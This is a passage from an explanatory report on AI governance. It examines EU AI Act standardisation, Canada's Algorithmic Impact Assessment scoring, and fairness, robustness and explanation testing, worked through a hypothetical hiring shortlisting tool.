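The European Commission reads the judgment narrowly. In its view, a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal cites it, so the public has no such right to drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. The European Ombudsman noted that the Court had taken no position on minutes and lists of participants, so a later case could address them.

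People who want to influence a standard gain a right to read it only after the committee has finished writing it. Before that, they can comment during the enquiry or take part through a national body, but a journalist can't read the minutes to find out who argued for a weaker requirement.

When the Commission gave this reading, it had not yet cited any standard for the AI Act. It cited EN 18286 in October 2026, so by that reading it must now disclose the standard on request, which is still less convenient than free publication. CEN and CENELEC reasonably worry that if everyone can get the text free, they will need another way to pay for the work. Public funding is the obvious alternative, since lawmakers chose to rely on these documents.

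### Do standards bodies have a mandate to decide questions of rights?

Critics also doubt whether standards committees should make some of these decisions at all, even if published minutes showed who made them. Galvagna (2023) argued in *Inclusive AI governance*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, that EU policymakers were relying on standards for detailed guidance on fundamental rights, but that the bodies writing those standards seemed to lack the expertise and legitimacy to provide it.

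*Standardised bias?* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025) develops the argument through Article 10 of the Act, which requires providers to look for and reduce certain biases in their data. Even engineers disagree about what counts as bias. JTC 21 could settle the question itself, though it arguably has no authority to do so, or seek a consensus among people with opposing interests, which may be impossible. A standard that avoids the dispute may be too vague to help anyone, while a very specific one may not suit AI's many uses.

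The committee's draft on bias, prEN 18283, shows how such a choice can look like a technical detail. As ETUC describes it, the draft addresses bias that the provider or deployer did not intend. Suppose an employer asks for a tool that favors applicants without career gaps. The tool would disadvantage women on average, but the preference would be intentional, so the employer might argue that the standard doesn't apply, although discrimination law still would.

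ETUC also objects to standards on some workplace subjects, such as employee engagement, which it thinks employers and unions should negotiate. The log of recruiters' reading times could be another such subject, because it shows how staff perform.

The Commission defends the system on the grounds that someone has to translate legal language into specifications, which takes technical skill and knowledge of the industry. This argument is convincing for the design of a test but less so for the pass mark, which is a value judgement.

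National votes provide a check, as the failed enquiry vote on EN 18286 shows. But standards bodies cast these votes, and they don't answer to an electorate. A group that can't afford to take part in Brussels will also struggle even more to take part in 34 countries. The Annex III organisations complain that uneven participation at national level weakens their influence.

The Commission's review is probably the best safeguard, and it has already caught one difference in values. Its officials rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a way to meet the Act's requirement for a quality management system, mainly because ISO treats risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights.

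The review is limited, however, because two of its criteria are hard to meet together when the law is vague. According to the European Commission's checklist, a standard should avoid interpreting the law and should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Setting a maximum gap between men and women, for example, would interpret the law, but setting no maximum would leave the choice to the provider. The draft standard on risk management leaves the choice to the provider by not specifying acceptable levels of risk.

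The Act remains binding whatever the committee writes, because authorities can rebut the presumption of conformity and member states can object to the standard itself. These protections depend on somebody noticing the problem, which rejected applicants can seldom do. The European Ombudsman also observed that, in practice, following harmonised standards can be a company's only way to show that it complies.

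On balance, the critics are right about thresholds and about which harms a standard covers, but much less so about methods of measurement. They have difficulty finding a better arrangement. BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, proposes in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) that laws of this type should be detailed enough to leave standards bodies little discretion, and that the Commission's internal scrutiny board should check that new proposals don't delegate lawmaking to those bodies. Elected politicians would then make these choices, but they would have to agree on a definition of fairness, which they avoided doing in the AI Act. Davis and Schmidt admit that criticising the lawmakers' decision is easier than finding a solution within the system the lawmakers chose.

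### Does the provider have to ask the people affected?

A committee that can't settle every question of rights could at least require providers to consult the people whose rights are at stake. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the enquiry draft of EN 18286, has an annex on consulting interested parties about fundamental rights, with a section on estimating the risk and impact for the people affected. But the annex is informative, so providers don't have to follow it.

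In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. The draft's definition of verification also mentions consultation, in a note listing activities that checks on fundamental rights "can include", such as talking to people the system may affect, or to civil society organisations on their behalf. Neither the annex nor the note requires the provider of the shortlisting tool to speak to any applicants.

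Suppose the provider did so anyway, and paid eight recent job applicants €150 per meeting to attend two meetings, for a total of €2,400. A woman who had spent two years caring for a child might ask how the tool treats a gap in a CV. The engineers could then test for this before selling the tool, instead of waiting for complaints that may never come. Someone else would probably ask about the 340 applications that no recruiter opens, and the provider would have to answer the people concerned, even if its answer stayed the same.

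A standard could require consultation in a way that allows for most of the reasons to leave it optional. Eight applicants can't speak for everyone who will apply, a small company may not know whom to invite, and a provider that has to hold a meeting may change nothing afterwards. The requirement might say that the provider shall consult people whom the system may affect, or organisations that represent them, and shall record what it changed as a result or why it changed nothing. An assessor could ask to see the record. This would still check only the process, but a provider would find it awkward to record that it had heard about the career gaps and done nothing.

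The annex may have changed before publication, so anyone relying on EN 18286 should check whether the final text uses "shall" or "should" for consultation. The Commission has now cited the standard, so a rejected applicant in the EU can ask the Commission for a copy.

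## What is checked at the design stage?

Consulting applicants helps most before an employer has signed a contract, while changing or dropping the shortlisting tool is still cheap. The usual check at this point is an impact assessment, a structured examination of whom a system could harm and how. The people planning the project normally carry it out, and for the shortlisting tool they would need to cover five things:

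- Purpose: What problem would the tool solve? "Recruiters take six weeks to read 400 applications" is a problem. "We want to use AI" isn't.
- Alternatives: Would a shorter application form or two temporary recruiters solve it as well?
- People affected: These include applicants and recruiters, but also people who never manage to apply. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Responsible AI in Recruitment* warns of "digital exclusion" of applicants who lack the skills or access to use the technology.
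- Severity and reversibility: What does a wrongly rejected applicant lose, and can anyone put it right? An employer can reconsider a rejection before the interviews, but hardly after someone else has started the job.
- Going ahead: What finding would make the employer abandon the project?

The last question gets the least attention in the tools that Kuehnert and colleagues reviewed.

### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

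Canada has gone furthest in turning such questions into a calculation. Since April 2020, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has required federal departments to complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, for new automated decision systems. The Directive covers any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", so a department that used the shortlisting tool would have to assess it even if a recruiter made the final choice. Private employers don't have to complete the questionnaire, although anyone may reuse it.

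The department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live, when it publishes the results. The current version has 65 questions about risks and 41 about how the department manages them, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of the revised questions. The department must explain which needs the system would meet, whether it considered alternatives without automation, and what would happen if it didn't use the system. The department also states whether any of the system's variables could be proxies (stand-ins) for protected characteristics. Career gaps, for example, can be a proxy for sex. It then rates how reversible the effects of a decision are, from "reversible" to "irreversible",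 and how long they last, from brief to perpetual. It also rates the harm to people the system wrongly overlooks, which may be the most important question for a shortlisting tool.

The answers earn points. The risk answers add up to a raw impact score R, with a maximum of 169, and the mitigation answers to a score M, with a maximum of 77. The final score depends on whether M reaches 80% of its maximum, or 61.6 points:

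- If M is below 61.6, the final score is R.
- If M is 61.6 or more, the final score is R minus 15%.

The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level, which determines the department's duties. The duties below come from the Directive's April 2023 text, which the government amended in June 2025.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
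| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to people affected | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published details of the system | Notice and published details of the system |
| Who may decide | The system alone | The system alone | A human makes the final decision | A human makes the final decision |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with a check that staff completed them |
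| Approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

Whatever the level, the department must consult its lawyers, test for unintended bias before launch, and tell people how they can challenge a decision.

No score automatically blocks a project, and even one that scored 100% could go ahead if the Treasury Board approved it. Answering the questions about purpose and alternatives may still lead a department to drop a bad idea.

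### A score for the shortlisting tool

Suppose a Canadian department wanted to use the tool for its own vacancies, with 400 applications per post and 360 of them unread. The maximum scores below are real, but the tool's points are invented to show the calculation.

| Risk area | Maximum | The tool | Main reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project | 22 | 9 | Hiring attracts public scrutiny, and applicants include disadvantaged groups |
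| System | 17 | 8 | A private company built and configured it |
| Algorithm | 15 | 10 | It is a trade secret and may use proxies for sex |
| Decision | 8 | 1 | It concerns employment |
| Impact | 52 | 31 | Qualified people may lose a job without anyone reading their application |
| Data | 55 | 33 | It uses personal information and past hiring decisions that may be biased |
| Total | 169 | 92 | |

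The raw score is 92 out of 169, or 54%. If the department earned 61 mitigation points (79%), it would get no deduction and the tool would be at Level III. A human would have to make the final decision, so the department could hardly let the tool reject 360 people without human review.

One more point for a safeguard would bring the mitigation total to 62 (81%), lower the score to 78.2, or 46%, and move the tool down to Level II. The department would no longer need its head's approval. It would also be free of the obligation that matters most to applicants, because the Directive would let the tool reject them on its own.

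It makes sense to reward safeguards, because a department that plans an audit trail and an appeals process early has made its system less dangerous. But the all-or-nothing rule rewards them badly. A department that raises its mitigation score from 20% to 79% gets no deduction, but at 80% it gets the full deduction. A deduction that grew with each point would be fairer and no harder to calculate.

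The weighting also makes consultation easy to skip. Consultation accounts for 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department that consulted no one could still earn 67 points, or 87%, and get the full deduction. But it would have to write down why it hadn't consulted the people most affected, and the public could read the reason.

Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know an answer should pick the option with the lowest score. This is sensible for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. It is harder to defend for risk questions, where an unknown risk is scored as a low one. The 2025 revision added an "unsure" option to a few questions, including whether the training data contain biases that could lead to discrimination.

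### What a real department answered

The Treasury Board Secretariat, which wrote the rules, has published its own assessment of Knockri, a commercial hiring tool that scores recorded interviews. The Secretariat planned to test it on about 350 candidates for administrative and executive jobs. Knockri transcribes each answer and calculates what share of a list of desired behaviours the candidate described.

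This was a milder use of AI than the shortlisting tool. An HR adviser would review every candidate whatever the score, and candidates could choose an interview in person instead. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* show 33 risk points, which fall into these groups:

| What the points were for | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Outside parties collected the training data and the interview recordings | 8 |
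| The organisation using the system didn't develop it | 4 |
| The system connects to other IT systems | 4 |
| The algorithm is a trade secret | 3 |
| Type and security of the data, and who controls them | 4 |
| The system partly automates a decision about employment | 3 |
| Effects on candidates, including how long they last and whether they are reversible | 6 |
| Effect on the environment | 1 |

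The team chose the mildest option for every effect on candidates. It expected "little to no impact" on their economic interests because the number of vacancies stays the same whoever gets hired, and because it assumed many candidates already had jobs. That is true of candidates as a group, but an individual can still lose a post because of a speech recognition error. *From Human Resources to Human Rights*, a paper on assessing hiring algorithms, identifies five human rights of job applicants that such tools can affect.

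The team also answered "no" when asked whether the system would use personal information as input, and that answer added no points. But the input was recordings of people describing their past work, and the department carried out a separate privacy assessment of the same pilot.

The team qualified for the deduction by a very small margin, with 37 of 46 possible mitigation points (80.4%). The deduction lowered its risk score from 33 of 126 possible points (26%, Level II) to 28 (22%, Level I). An earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* lists these maximums for the version of the questionnaire that the team used.

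One of those 37 points was for having undertaken a privacy impact assessment, but the form gives only an "estimated completion date" for it, April 2024. The department later published the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary for Using Artificial Intelligence to Automate Candidate Evaluations*. If the team had waited to claim that point until the assessment was finished, it would have had 36 points, or 78%, and the pilot would have been at Level II, which requires peer review and a notice to candidates.

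This doesn't mean the pilot harmed anyone. The department went beyond Level I by having a person review every candidate, and it planned to compare Knockri's scores with human ratings. But Knockri itself supplied the evidence that its software worked equally well across demographic groups, and an independent expert might have wanted to check that evidence.

In two of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, an employment insurance system for managing workload scored 30 and was at Level I, while one for reducing a backlog scored only 27 but was at Level II. The departments probably used different versions of the questionnaire. A score of 27 is above 25% of the maximum only if the maximum is below 108, and the hiring team's version had a maximum of 126.

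The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group that has followed the tool, reports that the officials who run it call it a work in progress. Updating it makes sense, but a reader who compares two published scores without checking which version of the tool produced each one may draw the wrong conclusion.

Three assessments are far too few to tell whether departments generally underrate their systems. But all three scored within a few points of the line between Levels I and II, where a single doubtful answer can determine whether anyone else reviews the system.

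### Four methods without an overall score

Etalab (2021), the French government's open-data agency, included the Canadian questionnaire and the EU expert group's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) in a comparison of assessment tools. It chose them partly because they were widely known and often pioneering.

ALTAI turns the seven requirements of the EU guidelines into questions that an organisation answers about its own system. It advises organisations to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights first. The online version produces a chart of the organisation's strengths and weaknesses, with recommendations. The chart has no legal consequences, so it can't trigger an outside review of a project.

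UNESCO published its Ethical Impact Assessment in 2023, mainly for public bodies that buy or develop AI. Assessors first examine whether an algorithm is a proportionate way to reach the goal, then work through the principles of UNESCO's Recommendation. A department considering the shortlisting tool would have to justify using AI at all before discussing the tool's accuracy.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted the HUDERIA methodology in November 2024. It covers risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and has four parts: a context analysis, engagement with stakeholders, an assessment of risks and impacts, and a plan for reducing them. The context analysis includes an early judgement on whether AI is a suitable solution.

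HUDERIA assesses a harm by its scale (how serious it is for a person), its scope (how many people it affects), its reversibility and its probability. For the shortlisting tool, a team would have to record separately how serious it is for an applicant to lose an interview and how many applicants lose one.

ISO/IEC 42005:2025 is the most flexible of these methods. It gives any organisation guidance on when to assess a system, whom to involve, what to document and how to fit the assessment into its wider risk management. A provider could use it for the impact assessment that ISO/IEC 42001 requires.

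| Method | Who answers | Is there a score? | Do affected people take part? | Is the result published? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canada's assessment | The department | Yes, with four levels | Optional, but the department must explain if they don't | Yes, compulsory |
| ALTAI | The organisation's own team | No overall score, but a chart | Encouraged | The organisation decides |
| UNESCO's assessment | The public body's project team | No overall score | Expected, as part of the assessment | Intended to be public |
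| HUDERIA | Whoever the national rules or the organisation appoints | No overall score | Yes, as a separate part, where appropriate | Depends on national rules |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | The organisation | No | The organisation decides | The organisation decides |

HUDERIA and UNESCO's assessment give affected people a bigger role than Canada's does, though neither goes as far as IEEE 7000, which starts from stakeholders' own values. Neither has cut-offs, so a team can't use an extra point to get below one. But unless national law adds a requirement, a team that rates a harm as severe under HUDERIA has no fixed duty to consult an expert or let a human decide. Canada's score is crude, but it triggers requirements, which is a good reason to repair it instead of abandoning it.

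### Can a project team assess itself?

In all five methods, the people who answer the questions usually belong to the organisation that wants the system. As in any self-assessment, they know the system best but have a reason to judge it leniently, even if they are honest. The Knockri team thought about the candidates at some length, but mostly about how faster and more consistent interviews would benefit them.

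An outsider would struggle to fill in the form, so it matters who checks the answers. The Canadian government has tried several ways of checking them.

One is publication, which works to some extent because anyone can add up the Knockri points and see how close the result was. But candidates are unlikely to search a government portal for a long questionnaire before an interview, and a critic who finds a mistake can't make the department correct it.

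Another is peer review. The Government of Canada's *Complete the review checklist* has reviewers check whether the answers are accurate, whether the documents support them, and whether any discrepancy points to a different impact level. But the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires review only at Levels II to IV, so it doesn't require anyone to check a team's answers if they were optimistic enough to put the project at Level I.

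Reviewers may also be less independent than the name suggests, because the department selects them and they can work for another government body or a contractor that the department pays.

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that the senior official in charge of the programme approve the assessment before publication, and the current instructions require approval. This gives the official a reason to read the answers, because their name is on the form. But the official also runs the programme that would use the system, so they are more likely to catch careless answers than overly optimistic ones.

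The revised questions may help more. The Knockri team had to say what the impact on candidates "will likely be". Teams must now say what it "may be" and describe the risks they identified. A team that reports no bias in its training data must also explain how it confirmed this. The government has produced guidance to make answers more consistent, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists this guidance among its supporting documents.

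Nobody outside the government has the job of checking the results. People consulted for the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* asked for external oversight and open data on whether departments comply. The Secretariat's response included guidance on peer review, which improves the reviews that take place but does not affect projects at Level I.

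Reviewing every Level I project would be expensive and mostly pointless, since many of them are harmless. A cheaper remedy would be to require a review whenever the 15% deduction moves a project down a level, and to check a random sample of the other Level I assessments. The Knockri pilot would then have had a reviewer, who could have started with the unfinished privacy assessment.

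## What is checked while a system is built and before it is released?

An impact assessment records what a team expects a system to do, and once engineers have collected data and trained a model, they can start measuring what it does. ISO/IEC TS 12791, a technical specification published in October 2024, is the most detailed guide to doing this for bias. It covers machine-learning systems that sort cases into categories or predict a number, so it fits the shortlisting tool well. The requirements described here come from the text that national bodies voted on that summer, ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024).

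### Documenting the data

The developer must document where its data came from, how it selected and collected them, and how people labelled them. A label is the answer the model learns to predict. For the shortlisting tool, the label might be whether a recruiter invited the applicant to an interview.

It would be useful to record, for example, that the tool was trained on 12,000 applications to one employer between 2019 and 2024, and that four recruiters made 70% of the decisions. An auditor could tell from this that the model has mostly learned the preferences of four people, but not whether those four were good judges.

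It also can't supply data that nobody has. ISO/IEC TR 24027, an older technical report on bias that India's standards body, BIS, also circulates, gives the example of software that recommends prisoners for parole. Its developers don't know whether the people who stayed in prison would have committed another crime. Similarly, employers don't know how well rejected applicants would have done the job.

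A company that buys data must get similar information from the seller, including the results of quality checks. The seller may withhold some of it for legal reasons but must disclose and justify the omission. ISO/IEC also recommends, but does not require, that sellers describe the working conditions of the people who labelled the data, because these conditions can affect their judgement.

### Testing the data before training

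Static testing means examining something without running it. TS 12791 requires developers to test their data this way, measuring its quality separately for each group that bias could harm. The measures they choose must show, among other things, whether the data resembles what the system will process in use and whether missing information is spread evenly across groups.

If employment dates were missing from 4% of men's applications and 12% of women's, deleting incomplete records, as engineers often do, would remove three times as large a share of the women. Filling the gaps with typical values could be just as bad if the missing dates mostly reflect career breaks.

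Labels need testing too. Two recruiters could rate the same 100 CVs and agree on 80. If each calls half the applicants qualified, they would agree on about 50 by chance, so they achieved 30 of the 50 possible agreements beyond chance. Statisticians call this a kappa of 0.6. But a high kappa only shows that the recruiters agree, and they may agree because they share the same prejudice.

To make these comparisons, the developer needs to know which group each person belongs to. ISO/IEC requires the developer to attach this information to the training records for testing if it can be worked out from the available data, even when it isn't one of the model's inputs. Removing sex from the inputs doesn't remove the risk of bias, because other details can stand in for it. TR 24027 gives the example of CV shortlisting, where a title such as "Mrs" or an occupation can act as a proxy for gender.

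A developer can look for such proxies by training a second model to predict each applicant's sex from the fields the tool still uses. If half the applicants are women and the second model is right 85% of the time, those fields clearly still contain information about sex. This test doesn't show whether the tool uses that information, which the developer can only find out by running the tool.

The EU's draft standard on datasets, prEN 18284, will define measures for this stage. ETUC lists representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness among the characteristics the standard covers.

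### Measuring bias in the shortlist

After training, the developer runs the model on applications it has not seen. For example, an employer might use the tool to choose people for a short phone interview, so it shortlists far more than 40 in 400. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 in group A and 250 in group B are qualified. In both groups, the tool shortlists 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones.

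| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qualified and shortlisted (true positives) | 400 | 200 |
| Qualified but rejected (false negatives) | 100 | 50 |
| Unqualified but shortlisted (false positives) | 100 | 150 |
| Unqualified and rejected (true negatives) | 400 | 600 |
| Selection rate: shortlisted ÷ all applicants | 50% | 35% |
| True positive rate: qualified and shortlisted ÷ all qualified | 80% | 80% |
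| False positive rate: unqualified and shortlisted ÷ all unqualified | 20% | 20% |
| Precision: qualified and shortlisted ÷ all shortlisted | 80% | 57% |

The impact ratio is the lower selection rate divided by the higher one, which here is 35 ÷ 50, or 0.70. The tool therefore fails a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, under which a ratio below four fifths, or 0.80, is generally evidence of adverse impact.

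The tool passes a check of true positive rates because qualified applicants have the same 80% chance of being shortlisted in either group. Unqualified applicants also have the same chance in either group, 20%. But 80% of the shortlisted applicants from group A are qualified, compared with only 57% of those from group B, so a recruiter who phones them may start to trust the tool's choices from group B less.

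A perfect tool, which shortlisted every qualified applicant and nobody else, would select 50% of group A and 25% of group B. Its impact ratio would be 0.50, which is worse than the flawed tool's ratio, while choosing applicants by lottery would give a ratio of about 1.

The impact ratio is still useful because the true positive rate depends on knowing who is qualified. If past recruiters undervalued group B, some of its 750 applicants labelled unqualified were actually qualified. Suppose there were 100 of them. The tool has learned to treat them like the other applicants labelled unqualified, and it shortlists 20. It therefore shortlists 220 of the 350 qualified applicants in group B, or 63%, compared with 80% in group A. The test would still report 80% for both groups because it uses the recruiters' labels. The impact ratio doesn't use these labels, so it can reveal a gap that the other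 measures miss because they rely on the old decisions.

### Why the tool can't pass every test

The conflict became well known through COMPAS, software that US courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among people who did not reoffend, the software had labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The company that made it replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups, and both claims were correct because they used different measures.

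Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed why this happens. The four kinds of outcome in the table are linked by arithmetic. If p is the share of a group that is qualified, then

false positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × true positive rate.

For group B, p is 0.25, so the formula gives 1/3 × 0.75 × 0.80, or 20%, as in the table. If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate but different values of p, their false positive rates have to differ.

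The provider could raise precision in group B to 80% while still finding 200 of its 250 qualified applicants, but this would worsen two other measures. The provider would have to shortlist only 50 unqualified people from group B instead of 150, which would cut an unqualified applicant's chance of being shortlisted in that group from 20% to under 7%, a third of the chance in group A. The selection rate for group B would fall to 25% and the impact ratio to 0.50.

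The provider needs to shortlist 400 people from group B to reach an impact ratio of 0.80. Only 250 people in that group are qualified, so at least 150 of the 400 will be unqualified and precision can't exceed 62.5%.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores. Their first condition is that a score means the same thing in each group, so that 70% of the people in each group with a score of 70% are qualified. The second is that qualified people have the same average score in each group, and the third is that unqualified people have the same average score in each group. All three can hold only if the groups have equal shares of qualified people or the tool predicts perfectly.

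These results concern exact equality, and small gaps may be tolerable, so they do not show that fairness is impossible. If group B had 450 qualified applicants instead of 250, the same tool would have an impact ratio of 0.94 and a precision of 77% in group B, and most people would probably accept it on every measure. The conflict between measures is serious when the groups differ a lot, or when biased labels make them appear to.

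A standard that covers such cases has to specify a measure or leave the choice to someone else. More research won't settle which measure to use, because that depends on whose complaint matters most. Someone in group B who cares about the group's share of jobs will look at the selection rate. A qualified applicant will care about the true positive rate, and an employer will probably look at precision.

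### How the standards handle the choice

TR 24027 defines four fairness measures and doesn't rank them. "Demographic parity" requires equal selection rates across groups, "equality of opportunity" requires equal true positive rates, and "predictive equality" requires equal false positive rates. "Equalized odds" requires both equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. The tool fails demographic parity by 15 percentage points and satisfies the other three exactly. None of the four requires equal precision. Smith (2023), in *Operationalising AI bias standards*, counts 23 types of bias in the report, which can help developers name a problem.

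The report suggests that developers choose and justify their measure before testing and fix the "delta", the largest difference between groups that they will accept. TS 12791 turns some of this advice into requirements. The organisation must set its tolerances before it evaluates the system, justify both the tolerances and its choice of measures in writing, and state any criterion about the system's outputs in numbers. This makes it harder to look at the results first and then pick the measure that came out best.

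But the organisation still makes the choice. ISO/IEC requires it to report and explain to relevant stakeholders any difference between groups in "functional correctness" (how well the system gives correct results). In the example, the tool gives the correct result for 800 of the 1,000 applicants in each group. A provider that measured accuracy and true positive rates would find no difference and have nothing to explain, although group B gets 150 fewer interviews. Developers who have identified a bias risk must consider how outcomes are distributed across groups when they choose the model's inputs, but this is a much weaker duty than limiting the gap.

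Davis and Schmidt stress that TS 12791 is a technical specification, not a standard. Following it therefore gives a provider no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, even though CEN-CENELEC has published a European edition, *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TS 12791:2024* (2024).

prEN 18283, the European draft on bias, is meant to fill this gap. According to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*, the committee circulated a working draft for five weeks of comment in March 2026, and ETUC proposed more guidance on reducing bias. The public draft in DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026) dates from November. Its abstract covers bias in data and bias from the algorithm's design, but gives no measure or threshold. It also keeps the link to what the provider and deployer specify, so a provider whose specification mentions only equal true positive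 rates might argue that the standard doesn't cover a gap in selection rates.

India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre took a more procedural approach in its 2023 standard, TEC 57050. An assessor examines the risk of bias before thresholds are set for the chosen measures and testing begins. Agarwal and Nene classify it as an assessment procedure that includes certification, which TS 12791 lacks. The thresholds still have to suit the system, so the standard doesn't settle whether 0.70 is acceptable for a hiring tool. The standard deals mainly with data in tables and with models that learn from labelled examples, so *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* (2025) proposes extending it. A tool that reads the free text of a CV, for example, uses data that isn't in tables.

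IEEE (2025) concentrates on measurement. Its standard, IEEE 3198, sets out the widely used definitions of fairness, the measures for each, how to calculate them, and test cases. Two laboratories that follow it should get the same number for the same tool, but they would still need to know which definition to apply.

Someone eventually has to decide whether these numbers show discrimination. Equinet's *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025), a guide for the public bodies that enforce equality law in Europe, lists unclear thresholds among the challenges those bodies still face. For hiring, a sensible minimum would be to publish the selection rates and true positive rates together, with the counts used to calculate them. An equality body could then see both the gap in interviews and the provider's defence of it.

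### How many applicants does a fair test need?

A test of the tool uses one sample of applicants, and another sample would give a somewhat different result. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% interval, calculated so that, over many samples, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true value.

The confidence interval for a ratio is usually calculated on a logarithmic scale. With 1,000 applicants in each group and selection rates of 50% and 35%, the standard error of the log ratio is √(0.50/500 + 0.65/350), or about 0.053. The 95% interval for the impact ratio runs from about 0.63 to 0.78. The whole interval is below 0.80, so the provider can be fairly confident that the tool fails the four-fifths rule.

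With 100 applicants in each group and the same rates, the interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.97. The true ratio could be well below or well above the threshold, so the test can't establish whether the ratio meets it.

The provider's earlier test, which shortlisted 16 of 200 women and 24 of 200 men, was even less conclusive. The interval for its ratio of 0.67 is about 0.37 to 1.22, so the test couldn't show that the tool met the provider's limit of 0.60, or even that it favoured men. Testing a tool that shortlists only one applicant in ten takes a much larger sample, because there are few successes to compare. At these rates, the provider would need about 2,200 women and 2,200 men for the interval to fall entirely below 0.80.

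The rule for unclear results therefore matters as much as the threshold. If a tool fails only when the whole interval lies below 0.80, a provider does best by testing on very few people. If it passes only when the whole interval lies above 0.80, the provider has a reason to collect more data, but a small company with a fair tool may never have enough. The second rule seems better for a product sold to hundreds of employers, who could pool their applications. TS 12791 requires representative test data, but that requirement doesn't set a minimum number of applicants.

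Smaller groups make the problem worse. TR 24027 warns that a system can be fair to women overall and to an ethnic minority overall, yet biased against women from that minority. A sample of 1,000 people from group B may contain only 60 women over 50. If a provider checks 20 such subgroups in an unbiased tool, it should expect about one to show a statistically significant gap by chance.

### Fairlearn, AI Fairness 360 and what they automate

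Software can calculate these measures for developers. Fairlearn, a free Python library that began at Microsoft and is now a community project, calculates any chosen measure for each group from a model's predictions and a list of group memberships. AI Fairness 360, which IBM released in 2018 and later gave to the Linux Foundation, includes more than 70 fairness measures. A developer could use either one to produce the table above in a few lines of code.

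AI Fairness 360 has been updated more slowly than Fairlearn. Version 0.12 of Fairlearn came out in December 2024. Version 0.6.1 of AI Fairness 360 came out in April 2024, and its two previous main versions were well over a year apart. Old code may stop working with newer versions of the libraries it depends on, so a provider should record which version of a toolkit it used and confirm that the toolkit still runs.

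Both packages also include methods for reducing a gap. They can reweight the training data so that underrepresented cases count for more, add a fairness condition to the training, or adjust the model's outputs afterwards. Adjusting the outputs may mean setting a different cut-off score for each group. That can equalise almost any one measure, but since 1991 US law has forbidden employers to use different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests. ISO/IEC similarly lists separate models for different groups among its techniques. A developer who picks a technique from such a list without asking a lawyer could break the law while trying to reduce a gap.

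Neither package can tell whether the labels are sound.

### Testing robustness

Robustness is a system's ability to keep performing properly when conditions change. To test the shortlisting tool, the developer might take 1,000 CVs, add a few typing errors to each, and count how many applicants cross the cut-off. If 30 do, the tool's decision changed in 3% of cases for a reason unrelated to the job.

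The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks, the type of model behind most current AI. Part 1 is an overview of the methods. Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods, which engineers use to try to prove mathematically that no input within a defined range can change the output. Agarwal and Nene describe Part 2 as a way to evaluate resistance to adversarial attacks, which use inputs designed to fool the model. Part 3, on statistical methods, was still a draft in early 2026, when ETUC reported that national bodies had until 27 April to vote on it.

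Statistical and formal methods support different claims. If the tool gives a stable result in 300 out of 300 random tests, the developer can say with 95% confidence that it fails in less than about 1% of similar cases. These tests give little evidence about what happens when an applicant deliberately searches for wording that lifts a CV into the top 40. A formal proof covers every input in its range, including the worst one, but that range may be as narrow as small changes to a few numbers, and the range of all reasonable ways to write a CV is hard to define.

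TS 12791 connects robustness with fairness by requiring tests of extreme inputs for each group at risk. In hiring, an extreme input might be a 45-year career or a degree from a country that hardly appears in the training data. If typing errors push 2% of native speakers and 6% of other applicants off the shortlist, an average across all applicants would not show that the second group is affected three times as often.

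A robust tool may still be a bad one. For example, a tool that always marks applicants down for career gaps, however they format the dates, will score very well on robustness.

### What explanation tools measure

SHAP and LIME were among the many explanation tools in Morley and colleagues' review. SHAP divides a model's score among the inputs, using a method from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players.

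An applicant might have ten years of experience and a career gap. The tool's average score is 50. Her score would be 66 based on her experience alone and 42 based on the gap alone, and it is 62 based on both. Experience therefore adds 16 points if SHAP counts it first and 20 if it counts it second, an average of 18. The gap subtracts 8 points if counted first and 4 if counted second, an average of 6. The net effect is 12 points, which is the difference between her score and the tool's average.

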